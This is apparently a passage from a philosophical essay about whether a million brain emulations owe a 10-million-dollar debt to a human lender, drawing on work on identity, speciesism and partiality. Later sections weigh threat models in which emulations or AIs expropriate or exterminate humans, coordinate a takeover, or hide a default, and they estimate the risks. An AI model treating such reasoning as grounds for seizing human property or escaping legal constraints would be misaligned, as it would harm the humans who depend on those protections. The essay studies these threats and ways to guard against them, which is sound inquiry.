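Most people don't seem to accept this excuse in more familiar cases. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told 289 Americans about a person who took out a 10,000-dollar loan and then needed replacement brain tissue after an accident. Some read that the patient had forgotten how to swim, and others that the patient had lost all moral conscience. Participants thought the loss of conscience came much closer to making the patient a different person. But 87 per cent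 said the patient still had to repay the loan, and the type of loss made no difference to their answers.

In a second experiment's scenario, surgeons swapped the brains of two women, one of whom owed 2,000 dollars. Among the 257 participants who thought somebody should still pay, 50 per cent took all the money from the account linked to the borrower's body, 21 per cent took it all from the account linked to her brain, and the rest split it. Hamm (2023) reports in *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* that accountants, lawyers and bankers were even more likely to assign the debt to the body.

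An emulation's hardware is the closest thing it has to a body. A debt that stayed with the hardware would work like a mortgage, which a lender can enforce against a house no matter who lives there. That would suit a loan that paid for the machines, but copies that had moved to other machines would no longer owe anything. These surveys show what people find natural, perhaps because banks identify customers by their documents and faces, but that doesn't settle who owes the money.

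### Estates and states

Even if the copies are new people, they may still have to pay. Parfit notes that most of us don't think children are bound by their parents' commitments. But when somebody dies in debt, the executor normally pays the creditors before giving the heirs anything, and the heirs don't usually have to make up a shortfall out of their own money. On this model, if the copies inherited the 10 million dollars from the original borrowers, they should repay all of it, and if they inherited only 4 million, they would owe 4 million.

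Citizens of a state can even owe money that they never borrowed or inherited. Britain paid off the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, with taxes from people nearly all born after the war. Parfit compares the survival of a person to that of a nation, which depends on continuity in its people and political system. An emulation clan with a common treasury and a way of making joint decisions might continue in the same way, however many of its members came and went.

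The comparison with states depends on the clan having such institutions. A million copies who scattered to different employers and never pooled their money would be more like the descendants of one family. A copy that left the clan might have to pay its 10-dollar share if it had benefited from the loan. States are also an awkward model because people disagree about whether citizens must repay money that a dictator borrowed and spent on himself or on oppressing them.

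### Debts that were never fair

In the repayment case, the terms were fair. Suppose instead that the lender advanced 1 million dollars at 26 per cent interest, and the debt grew to about 10 million in ten years. If the emulations understood the terms and had other offers, they made a bad bargain but perhaps a binding one. If the lender threatened to delete them unless they signed, she can't complain that they are breaking a promise. Rawls held that a promise must be voluntary to bind, and that the practice behind it must be just.

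The emulations may still have to return what they received. At 5 per cent interest, 1 million dollars would have grown to about 1.6 million, so a court might order them to pay that and let them keep the other 8.4 million. They could keep it because the lender never had a fair claim to it, even if she had a better use for the money.

Her wealth may also have an unjust source. Caplan predicts that most emulations would effectively be slaves, that their owners would threaten them with horrible pain unless they worked as hard as they could, and that this would make humans fabulously rich. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, but if they are, much of this wealth would come from forced labour, and under Nozick's theory its owners would have no right to it.

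Suppose the lender made her 10 million dollars by forcing 100,000 emulations to work for ten years and keeping the 10 dollars a year that each should have earned above its running costs. She then owes those workers 10 million dollars in back pay, plus any compensation for their treatment. If they are the borrowers, the two debts at least cancel out, and Ross's duty of reparation would now bind her rather than them.

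Something similar happened to humans in 1825, when France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs to compensate former colonists for what they had lost in the revolution, including the people they had enslaved. Haiti had to borrow from French banks to make the first payment. That debt had a sum and a date, as the lender's does, but few people would now say that the Haitians wronged anyone by wanting to keep their money.

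The borrowers can't use this defence merely because they are emulations too. If the lender exploited a different population, the borrowers still had the use of 10 million dollars that did not belong to them. The workers who earned the money have a better claim to it than either the lender or the borrowers, however much good the borrowers could do with it.

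## Whether humans and emulations may favour their own

A human deciding the repayment case might side with the lender without any argument about debts, because the lender is human and the borrowers are software. Most people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers, and most governments do more for their citizens than for foreigners. If this partiality extends to humanity as a whole, a human could accept that emulations have equal moral status and still put the lender first.

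Someone might favour a living human over an emulation because of her species, because they know her personally, or because they belong to the same community. Today these reasons mostly favour the same people, since everyone's friends and colleagues are human. They could conflict in a world with emulations, where someone's brother might be an emulation and the living human a stranger on another continent.

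Even in the destitute version, partiality would also have to justify a human judge in giving the lender's welfare 600 times the weight of an emulation's. A mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, or perhaps five, but few people would let her sacrifice 600, and the lender isn't the judge's child. Partiality is more useful to someone who already refuses to add up small gains and only needs a reason to prefer one person to another.

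### The human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". One of his examples, according to the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, is a fire in which rescuers do everything they can as soon as they hear that a human is trapped inside, without asking what the person is like. Critics call this attitude speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism, and ask why being human should matter.

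In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) sets out and defends Williams's answer. Williams holds that we can favour humans without believing they are important to the universe, which has no point of view. Humans just "matter more to us". A critic might base moral concern on rationality or self-awareness instead, but Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we value them, they have the same standing as being human, which we also value. If they are supposed to be better regardless of anyone's point of view, the critic is relying on the cosmic importance that Williams rejects.

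Williams saw a difference between favouring humans and racism. Racists who try to justify their racism usually make false claims, for example about intelligence. People who favour humans seldom give a further reason, perhaps because their concern for humanity is as basic as anything they could cite in its support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could also stop giving reasons and say that race simply matters to him. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work in human life, and that what might happen in some other possible world is irrelevant.

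That reply is less convincing once emulations exist. Williams observed that oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, which other animals will never do. Emulations could speak for themselves from their first day. They would ask the lender's supporters for reasons in a language both sides grew up speaking, and the answer "because she is human" would sound much like what dominant human groups have told people who demanded equality.

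To show what rejecting the human prejudice might involve, Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that removing our prejudices, or us, would improve the universe. A strictly impartial person might have to help them. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared resisting the aliens to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it.

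Singer replied in 2009 that we should answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He considered loyalty to one's species a tribal instinct, like standing by one's race or religion no matter what it does. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would see no alternative to removing humanity, but he would accept humanity's removal if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

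Someone can side with Williams against the aliens and still rule against the lender. His example is about the survival of a whole group and its way of life, and loyalty to a group doesn't require supporting every member in every dispute with an outsider. Singer's answer doesn't settle the loan either, because a human who thinks it is right to pay debts can follow his advice and repay the lender.

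Williams and Singer also disagreed about the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who cares equally about everyone. Williams thought that anyone who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer objected that the observer would take on the pleasures too, though Grau doubts that they would be much consolation. An observer who cared only about suffering would favour the destitute lender, since the emulations stand to lose only pleasant time. The emulations' case therefore depends on an observer who also counts pleasures, as Singer's does.

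McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that some special relations give people agent-relative reasons to be more generous, which apply only to those in the relation. A father, for example, has a reason to pay his daughter's school fees that his neighbour doesn't have. But McMahan doubts that membership of the same species is such a relation. He compares it to membership of the same race because it is a matter of ancestry or genes, without the personal closeness of parenthood or the shared values of a culture.

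McMahan also considers whether partiality to our species might be useful, since it encourages people to look after severely disabled humans. He thinks it does more harm than good because it also encourages us to ignore the interests of animals, who are far more numerous. The same objection would apply to ignoring the interests of emulations if they vastly outnumbered humans.

### Is an emulation one of us?

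In his comparison with race, McMahan assumes that species is a biological category. Grau thinks Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and already has moral content. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that we wouldn't mind much, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau instead infers that we would still regard the silicon people as human in the sense we care about. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine artificial people living in a society where nobody, including themselves, knows they are artificial. They argue that demoting these people when the truth came out would be a cruel mistake and would turn species membership into a fetish.

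Neither the biological nor the everyday idea of humanity helps the lender much. Under the biological idea, favouring humans looks like favouring a race. The everyday idea may include emulations, who remember human childhoods and may still have human husbands and wives.

The silicon people in Savulescu's example live like everyone else, but an emulation can pause for a century or meet 10,000 copies of itself, so it might gradually stop being human in the everyday sense. If so, an emulation scanned last week would have a better claim to be one of us than one that had run for thousands of subjective years. But recently copied emulations are also the easiest to dismiss as duplicates, so the emulations most like us might have the weakest claim to count separately.

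Even philosophers who defend speciesism needn't exclude emulations. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that people have thought being human was sufficient for our moral status, but never that it was necessary. People have always been able to imagine other species as their moral equals, such as the customers in a *Star Wars* cantina. Qi, in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, defends a "mitigated" speciesism, on which we have special obligations to fellow humans but need not always put their interests before the comparable interests of other animals. If the same holds for emulations, a human judge might use these obligations to break a tie in the lender's favour, but would need a stronger reason to favour the lender over a million emulations.

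### Friends and relatives

Partiality to friends and family is much less controversial. As Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) explain in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that some relationships are valuable in themselves and create responsibilities that don't derive from more general duties. A man who visits a sick friend only because hospital visits do some good overlooks the reason their friendship gives him to go. Scheffler also thinks these responsibilities conflict with equal concern for outsiders, so we have to balance the two.

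In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler (2004) compares reasons that come from relationships with reasons that come from personal projects, such as writing a novel. Both can justify partiality, but neglecting a friend in need is wrong, whereas giving up on a novel usually isn't. An emulation that wants 10 dollars for its own leisure is therefore free to give up that leisure, and owing someone the money is a good reason to do so. If it wanted the money for another emulation that it loved, it would have a responsibility to that emulation as well as to its creditor.

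Niko Kolodny explains which relationships matter by appealing to shared history. Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny doesn't say why or how shared history matters, and so can't defend his claims about which relationships call for partiality. Brewer-Davis argues that it matters because two people who share a history have influenced each other, including what each believes.

Either account is hard to extend to a whole species. A human judge who has never met the lender has no history with her and has had no influence on her. They share ancestors, but so do humans and chimpanzees, and an emulation has the same human ancestry as the person it copies. *The justification of national partiality* asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race, and approaches the question by examining how far the relations that justify partiality hold between compatriots. Members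 of a nation at least live under the same government and pay for the same hospitals, while two humans picked at random may share nothing comparable.

The lender could also have personal ties to some of the borrowers. Suppose the million emulations are ten thousand copies each of a hundred people, one of whom was her son. Ten thousand borrowers now remember her bringing them up. If that history is really theirs, they have a reason to look after her that the other 990,000 lack, and she has a reason to forgive their share of the debt. But she could hardly give each of them the attention she once gave her son, and in time they might feel closer to each other than to her.

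In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld suggests that emulations might come to give moral weight to clans of copies rather than to individual copies. Emulations that refused to create short-lived copies would lose out to those that did, so the survivors might care less about the death of one copy as long as others continued. Oesterheld thinks arguments like this should shift our expectations by a few percentage points at most. But he finds it obvious that emulations would be far more likely than humans to reject discrimination based on what a mind runs on.

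Emulations like these would have little loyalty to emulations in general. If there were a hundred clans of equal size, a borrower who cared only about its own clan would be defending 100,000 dollars of the 10 million. It would favour the other 99 clans no more than it favoured the lender.

### Colleagues, strangers and racism

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers the view that communities or species may favour their own members over equally deserving outsiders with the same moral status. States similarly spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar views to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy.

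Shulman and Bostrom point out that emulations' minds are so similar to ours that differences between minds don't justify treating them differently. Such differences might justify treating other digital minds differently, since those can be very unlike human minds and may have different needs. Two digital minds might differ more than a human and a cat do.

A better answer appeals to community. Perhaps people may favour those who take part in their social lives over remote strangers, whatever they are made of. This principle isn't racist in itself, but it doesn't reliably favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would include digital minds who work as administrators, advisers or personal assistants, and that we might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world. An emulated lawyer who has looked after a family's affairs for twenty years is part of their community,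 while the lender may not be.

A principle that lets people favour members of their own community can protect racism if we take existing communities for granted. White people who kept Black people out of their neighbourhoods and schools could have said they were only favouring their own community. If humans excluded emulations from their institutions, they could not fairly cite the resulting lack of social ties as a reason to neglect them.

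Some emulations might live apart from humans even if nobody excluded them. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a human, a one-minute wait for a human's answer would feel like almost 17 hours. Fast emulations would probably spend most of their time with each other, while slower ones might have human friends. A judge who favoured members of the community might then have to treat two copies of the same person differently because they ran at different speeds.

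Partiality towards colleagues may also be limited to certain matters. According to *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, many people think partiality can be justified among colleagues, neighbours, fellow union members and compatriots, but this partiality may apply only in the context they share. A teacher might help a colleague prepare lessons before helping a stranger, but have no reason to save the colleague first from a sinking ship. If so, a human who works with some of the borrowers has no special reason to support them in a dispute over a private loan.

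### Looking after humanity first

Sebo offers a more modest reason to favour humans. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain, he thinks we may give some priority to those with whom we have social bonds, those we are well placed to help, and those we have harmed, who may include animals. But he denies that humans matter more than other beings or that we owe them more in general. People also need to look after themselves to keep looking after others, and Sebo applies this to the whole species. Because humanity is still early in its education and development, he thinks it has a right, and even a duty, to put itself first to some extent for now.

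Most of these reasons apply less strongly to emulations. We often know better how to help a nearby human than a distant insect, but an emulation can explain what it needs and receive a payment within seconds. If humans had forced emulations to work, that harm would be a reason to favour the emulations. Humanity's need for education might justify keeping money for schools or research, but a more luxurious retirement for one lender would do little to educate anyone.

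Sebo also intends this priority to be temporary. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate a further limit with a case in which a trolley will hit either a human stranger from another country or two ants. Most people would save the stranger even if they had no special relationship with that person and the ants came from their own garden, so relationships can't be their reason.

### What creators owe

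Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that humans could owe more to artificial beings that humans created than to human strangers. People who deliberately create a being with a human-like mind become responsible for its welfare, much as parents are for a child's. They should support it, or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and should not give it features that condemn it to misery. People who buy or adopt such a being take on similar responsibilities. Someone with complete control over a simulated world would have obligations more like those of a god.

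Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the opposite view, that artificial beings owe their creators everything. In their example, a robot with a human-like mind costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the life it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son so that they can afford a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him, even if he owes them his existence.

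The lender paid for the hardware that first ran the borrowers, so she may have some of a creator's responsibilities. Charging people for their own creation can seem wrong, like parents billing their daughter for her birth. But Schwitzgebel and Garza recognize that beings with mature judgment from the beginning are less like children. In Hanson's proposal, an adult upload could agree to a loan before making copies. Parents can lend a grown daughter money for a house and expect repayment while still having special duties to her.

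Those duties might require the lender to wait if repayment would force the emulations to shut down. It is harder to believe that she must give up 10 million dollars so that contented adults can have more leisure. Other emulations may also be more responsible for most of the borrowers than she is, because they decided to copy themselves.

If creating new minds brings such responsibilities, humans could protect themselves by not creating those minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's 2010 argument that we have moral reasons to oppose creating "posthumans" with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being. Once they existed, they would have the stronger claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to give up everything. These reasons may be human-relative, so posthumans would not share them. *Partiality for Humanity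 and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) examines a related argument that we may oppose radical changes to human nature because it is ours, even if it has no special value in itself.

Agar's argument accepts that the new beings' claims would be stronger than ours. A couple might similarly decide not to have a child because they know they would have to put the child first. That can be a good reason, but it doesn't allow them to neglect a child they already have. The emulations in the repayment case already exist, and the lender helped to pay for them, so she can no longer use this argument. The emulations could still use it against engineers who wanted to build even cheaper minds with a stronger claim to the money.

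### Which side people would take

Surveys suggest that many human judges would lean towards the lender, although no study seems to have asked people to weigh emulations against a human creditor. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports a nationally representative American survey with 3,500 participants across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 per cent supported banning it, which suggests that many people, like Agar, would prefer to avoid the problem. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) finds some public agreement that sentient AI would deserve moral consideration, but less than humans do.

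An experiment by Allen and Caviola (2024) came closer to the repayment case, because it asked about hypothetical digital humans. Participants initially valued them much less than chimpanzees. They then had a short conversation with a language model instructed to persuade them that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming ordinary ones. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* reports that their moral concern increased significantly. If one conversation can change people's views, perhaps neither their initial preference for biological humans nor their new view is a deep conviction.

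Emulations might also win more sympathy from a human jury by talking about their feelings than about their independence. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration for it more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy made it seem more threatening.

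Other studies measured approval of uploading itself, though someone can disapprove of uploading and still treat uploads fairly. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity or were more prone to sexual disgust tended to condemn uploading, while those who knew more science fiction tended to approve. A survey of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found the least approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered.

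All these findings are about attitudes. Most people would probably prefer their own kind whether or not they were entitled to, so the surveys can't show that partiality towards the lender is justified.

### The same permission for both sides

Suppose a human trustee holds the 10 million dollars and may favour the lender because the lender is also human. An emulation in the same job could then favour the borrowers because they are also emulations. If the two trustees have equal moral status, it is hard to see why only the human should have this permission. The principle that trustees may favour their own kind would lead them to opposite decisions, so it can't show that the lender should be paid.

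McMahan similarly argues that if humans have special reasons to favour other humans, a Martian doesn't share them, except perhaps indirectly, in the way that we have reasons to be considerate towards other people's pets. A Martian judge would have to decide the repayment case by considering the debt and what each side stood to lose.

We usually expect human judges to be impartial. A judge should let somebody else hear a lawsuit involving her daughter, because the judge's partiality is a reason not to trust her decision. If belonging to the same species were a similar tie, no human or emulation could properly judge a dispute between humans and emulations. A society with both would have to ask its judges to set this loyalty aside, as we already ask judges to set aside loyalty to their race or religion.

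In the repayment case, the emulations hold the money, so a general permission to favour one's own would help them more than the lender. But that permission normally covers only what people are free to give away. A father may spend his wages on piano lessons for his daughter while strangers go hungry, but he may not spend money he owes a plumber on them. McMahan thinks that special relations can require us to be more generous to some people, but that our fundamental reasons not to kill or harm someone depend on what that individual is like. The emulations' affection for one another therefore doesn't weaken their reasons not to harm the lender.

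If the father needs the plumber's money in an emergency, to buy medicine that will save his daughter's life, many people would excuse him for paying late. Partiality may matter here, because he might be excused for putting his daughter first, while an official with no connection to her would have to follow the rules. He would still owe the money afterwards. Emulations could make the same excuse if repayment meant losing a member of their clan forever, but in the repayment case they all keep running, and their loss would be closer to piano lessons than to medicine. Even the father's excuse becomes much weaker if the plumber also needs the money to save a sick daughter.

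## Reasons to repay that do not rest on the debt

An emulation that cares only about total welfare will not treat its promise or the lender's right to the money as reasons in themselves to repay her. It might still have reason to repay, because a default could weaken the system of property that the emulations themselves depend on. A settlement that gives humans a small share of the world's wealth might also be better than a struggle over all of it.

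### Who would be next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks again, as he did in his 1994 essay, why short people don't revolt tonight and kill all the tall ones. He answers that they know blond people might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. The first attack is hard to organize, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Later attacks are easier, and everybody has more reason to fear the next one. Victims who are well integrated into society also hear about the plan early and can fight back or suggest another target.

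Hanson thinks the same fears could protect humans. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares us to people choosing a country to retire to, who need their neighbours to respect other people's savings but not to share their values. He therefore wants robots to keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves. *Chalmers Reply #2* extends this to contracts. If courts consistently enforce the contracts that older generations use to save for retirement, later generations should hesitate to break them, because larger institutions also depend on contract law. The loan in the repayment case is a contract of this kind.

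Emulations would have retirements of their own to protect. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that those that last have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, which is about five weeks of human time. They then retire to a slower speed and, like the lender, live on what others owe them. An emulation that helps establish that idle creditors need not be paid could be one itself within weeks. But most of the emulations Hanson describes are temporary copies that last only a few hours, and many of those have no retirement to protect.

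Assadi makes a similar argument about AI systems in general in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take all of it and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody would wonder whose property was next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. His main historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops. Assadi says in Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. Confiscation was not the only cause, because a civil war was also under way.

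This argument doesn't require humans to be useful. Assadi imagines a world with weak, medium and strong AIs, in which the strong ones consider robbing humans because humans no longer produce anything. The weak AIs will be obsolete one day too, so they have reason to object. Even if the strong AIs could never become obsolete, they might need the weak ones as workers, and the weak ones could respond to the robbery by striking or demanding higher wages.

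Somebody who counts everyone's welfare should take even a tiny risk of such a breakdown seriously. If it cut incomes by two-thirds for three years, each emulation would lose about 3.3 units of welfare on the logarithmic curve, compared with the 0.69 it gains by keeping its 10 dollars. If only the million borrowers were affected, default would do more expected harm than good only if it raised the chance of a breakdown by more than about 21 percentage points. But if a trillion emulations lived under the same law, an increase of about one in five million would be enough. Nobody knows whether one unpaid loan in such a large economy would add even that much risk.

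### Forty per cent a year

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world. He thought ems might be reluctant to rob or kill them if both groups relied on connected legal and financial systems and kept up social ties. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a small risk in each em generation becomes a large one for humans. If each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he put the chance per human year at around 40 per cent. That corresponds to about 100 generations:

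1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

At 1,000 times human speed, 100 generations a year means a new one every ten subjective years. If each generation lasted 25 subjective years, which is closer to the human length, there would be 40 a year and the annual risk would be 18 per cent. That is still far too high for a lender who plans to live on her money for 50 years, since her chance of keeping it for all 50 would be about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to be 90 per cent, the risk per generation would have to be about one hundredth of Caplan's figure.

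Caplan expects the risk to rise over time as ems develop a separate identity and social network. But we don't know the true risk, and each generation that passes peacefully is some evidence that it is lower than Caplan assumed.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. Caplan was unimpressed and repeated that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out within the first year. At 40 per cent a year, however, extinction becomes more likely than not only in the second year. The two later debated in public, and Caplan reports in *Against Robotic Panic* that Hanson eventually admitted he saw a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. If that report is accurate, they disagreed less about the danger than about how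 reassuring Hanson's book should sound.

Bostrom and Shulman have a similar worry. If wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical frequency but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. They conclude that human security requires extraordinarily stable institutions.

Caplan's arithmetic shows that the lender can't count on keeping her money, but the emulations may still have reason to repay her. With a risk of 0.5 per cent per generation, they would expect one expropriation in 200 generations, which most human societies would consider very stable. They could have good reason to uphold the law throughout their own lives, even though a human who had to live through thousands of their generations would be foolish to rely on it.

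### A default that sets no precedent

The stability argument gives the emulations a reason to repay only if other people would find out about a default and conclude that they could be next. If the emulations could hide it, for instance by faking a bankruptcy, this reason would disappear. But a million borrowers would have to keep the secret, and if each had a 1 in 200,000 chance of giving it away, the chance that nobody did would be less than 1 per cent. Copies of one person might keep a secret better than strangers would, or the same question might get all of them to reveal it. A default on the destitute lender would be easier to hide, because she will soon be dead.

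A public default might also do little damage if everyone saw it as an exception. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone the strong try to dominate. People who break that commitment to loot a minority end up in a smaller group with a precedent for looting minorities. But if an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, the looting may look like "a special case" that nobody expects to happen again. Having a biological brain is a very clear boundary. A commenter on Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* objects that robots would have just such a boundary to organize around.

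Filan points out that humans kill pigs without worrying that this sets a bad example for how AI will treat humans. Assadi replies that animals can't understand a trade and don't respect one another's lives. He thinks a better comparison is between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand how Amazon works, but he understands enough about buying and selling to be part of the same legal system, and Amazon doesn't take his ice cream.

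The removal of the Cherokees is a worse example from history. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, they adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the federal government forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. White Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next. Assadi considers the removal irrational because it gave Native peoples further west good reason to distrust American promises and fight. That did harm white Americans, but the property system they used among themselves survived.

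Assadi's most plausible example of a profitable total expropriation is Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He stresses that the two peoples had never shared a system of property, whereas humans and AIs could share one from the start. He also points out that conquerors often don't take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Spanish admitted the Aztec royal family to their nobility. But the Spanish did so because it made Mexico easier to govern, and the lender has nothing comparable to offer.

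Taking part of a group's property can also be profitable. Jefferson planned to pressure Native peoples into giving up most of their land in return for tools and training. Assadi told Filan that this was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. Emulations could take part of what humans own by taxing interest heavily. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* suggests the simpler method of letting hyperinflation destroy the value of old wealth. Even if the borrowers then repaid every dollar on time, the lender could buy almost nothing with the money.

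Emulations might also find it unusually easy to unite against humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people, so if all the copies of each person act together, a few hundred decisions could be enough. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly, or if a single AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else.

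The best protection against this is to blur the boundary between humans and emulations. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* recommends a wide variety of minds, including mixtures of human and machine, and warns against separate laws for each group. Hanson warns against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property. If some of the lender's relatives are emulations and some emulations have human business partners, it is harder to treat her as a special case.

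A rule that debts to humans don't count would also hurt emulations at first. Humans own most of the wealth when Hanson's scenario begins, so emulations who stopped repaying them would lose their main source of loans. This loss would shrink as the human share of wealth fell, so the stability argument protects human lenders best while they are rich.

### Three ways to divide everything

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares three ways of dividing all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are minds that need far fewer resources for the same benefit.

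| Division | How a total utilitarian would rate it | How an ordinary human would rate it |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | Very poor | Best |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | Best | Very poor |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps more than 90% as good as A |

C does well in both columns because the two sides need such different amounts. By utilitarian standards, it sacrifices only one ten-thousandth of the welfare that the resources could produce. It leaves humans with a tiny share of the resources, but digital minds could make the world so rich that this share would still be a fortune.

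Suppose that neither side knows who will end up in control, and that the winner will take everything. If we score losing as zero, the utilitarian should prefer that gamble to C only if the chance of getting B is above 99.99 per cent, and humans should prefer it only if their chance of getting A is above 90 per cent. The two chances can't both be that high, so at least one side should want to settle, and unless one side is very likely to win, both should. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error and respects people's differing values.

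The 90 per cent is harder to justify with the logarithmic curve. On that curve, humans lose as much welfare when C is chosen over A as they would gain from four tenfold increases in wealth. If the economy becomes a million times larger, which is six tenfold increases, C gives humans only a third of the improvement over today that they would get from A. For C to give them 90 per cent of that improvement, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

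The estimate is more plausible if human welfare has a ceiling. At the Gallup polls' rate of 0.3 points per doubling of income, someone who starts at 5 out of 10 would reach the top of the scale after about 17 doublings, which would make them roughly 100,000 times richer. If the economy were a billion times larger and the human population stayed the same, 0.01 per cent of it would be enough to bring everyone to the top.

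Bostrom and Shulman later suggested three minimum levels for humanity, and the case for each is weaker than for the one below it. The lowest is a fantastically good life for everybody, the second is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, and the highest is perhaps 10 per cent of all wealth for existing humanity as a whole. For eight billion people, the second comes to 0.0008 per cent of those resources, which is well within the human share in C, but the highest is a thousand times what C offers.

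### What repayment costs each emulation

With a million borrowers, the debt equals everything they earn in a year. With more borrowers, it quickly becomes a trivial expense for each.

| Number of borrowers | Cost to each | Share of a year's income | Running time at normal speed | Total gain from keeping the money, compared with the comfortable lender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 dollars | 100% | 1 year | 7,700 to 1 |
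| 1 billion | 1 cent | 0.1% | Almost 9 hours | 11,000 to 1 |
| 10 billion | A tenth of a cent | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 11,000 to 1 |
| 1 trillion | A thousandth of a cent | 0.0001% | 32 seconds | 11,000 to 1 |

As the number of borrowers grows, the ratio in favour of keeping the money rises slightly and then levels off, while each borrower's share of the repayment keeps falling. With ten billion borrowers, the debt is 0.01 per cent of one year's income, the same proportion that humans receive in C. A population large enough to make the lender's claim look insignificant can therefore repay her with almost no effect on its members.

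This won't persuade a strict utilitarian, because thirty-two seconds each for a trillion emulations is still a million years. But a low cost per head makes agreement much easier. A borrower who is only slightly worried about unrest, or slightly unsure about utilitarianism, has enough reason to give up a cent. Repayment wouldn't need everyone's support either. If a tenth of a billion borrowers paid the whole debt, it would cost them ten cents each, which they could afford by running 1 per cent slower for a year.

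With a million borrowers, full repayment is expensive, but they could compromise by paying part of the debt. Suppose they pay the destitute lender 1 million dollars, or one dollar each. She gets 20,000 dollars a year for 50 years instead of 200,000. By the polls' measure, a tenfold drop in income lowers wellbeing by about one point out of 10. If each of her years would have been a 10 with full repayment, it is now a 9, and she keeps 90 per cent of the wellbeing that full repayment would have given her. The emulations keep nine dollars each and about 93 per cent of their gain.

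This split scores almost as well on both sides as Shulman and Bostrom's C. It still doesn't maximize welfare, because the emulations' dollars are worth about 22,000 points to them in total and her life is worth 450. But the ratio against her drops from 600 to 1 to about 50 to 1, since the first million does her far more good than the other nine. The comfortable lender gains much less from such a deal. An extra 20,000 dollars a year gives her less than a quarter of the benefit of full repayment, so she has good reason to hold out for the rest.

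### Keeping the bargain

Repayment costs each emulation only one cent if there is one lender. If a billion emulations owed the same sum to each of a thousand lenders, repayment would again cost each emulation a full year's income. It would take 80 quintillion emulations, each paying 0.01 per cent of one year's income, to give 10 million dollars to each of eight billion humans.

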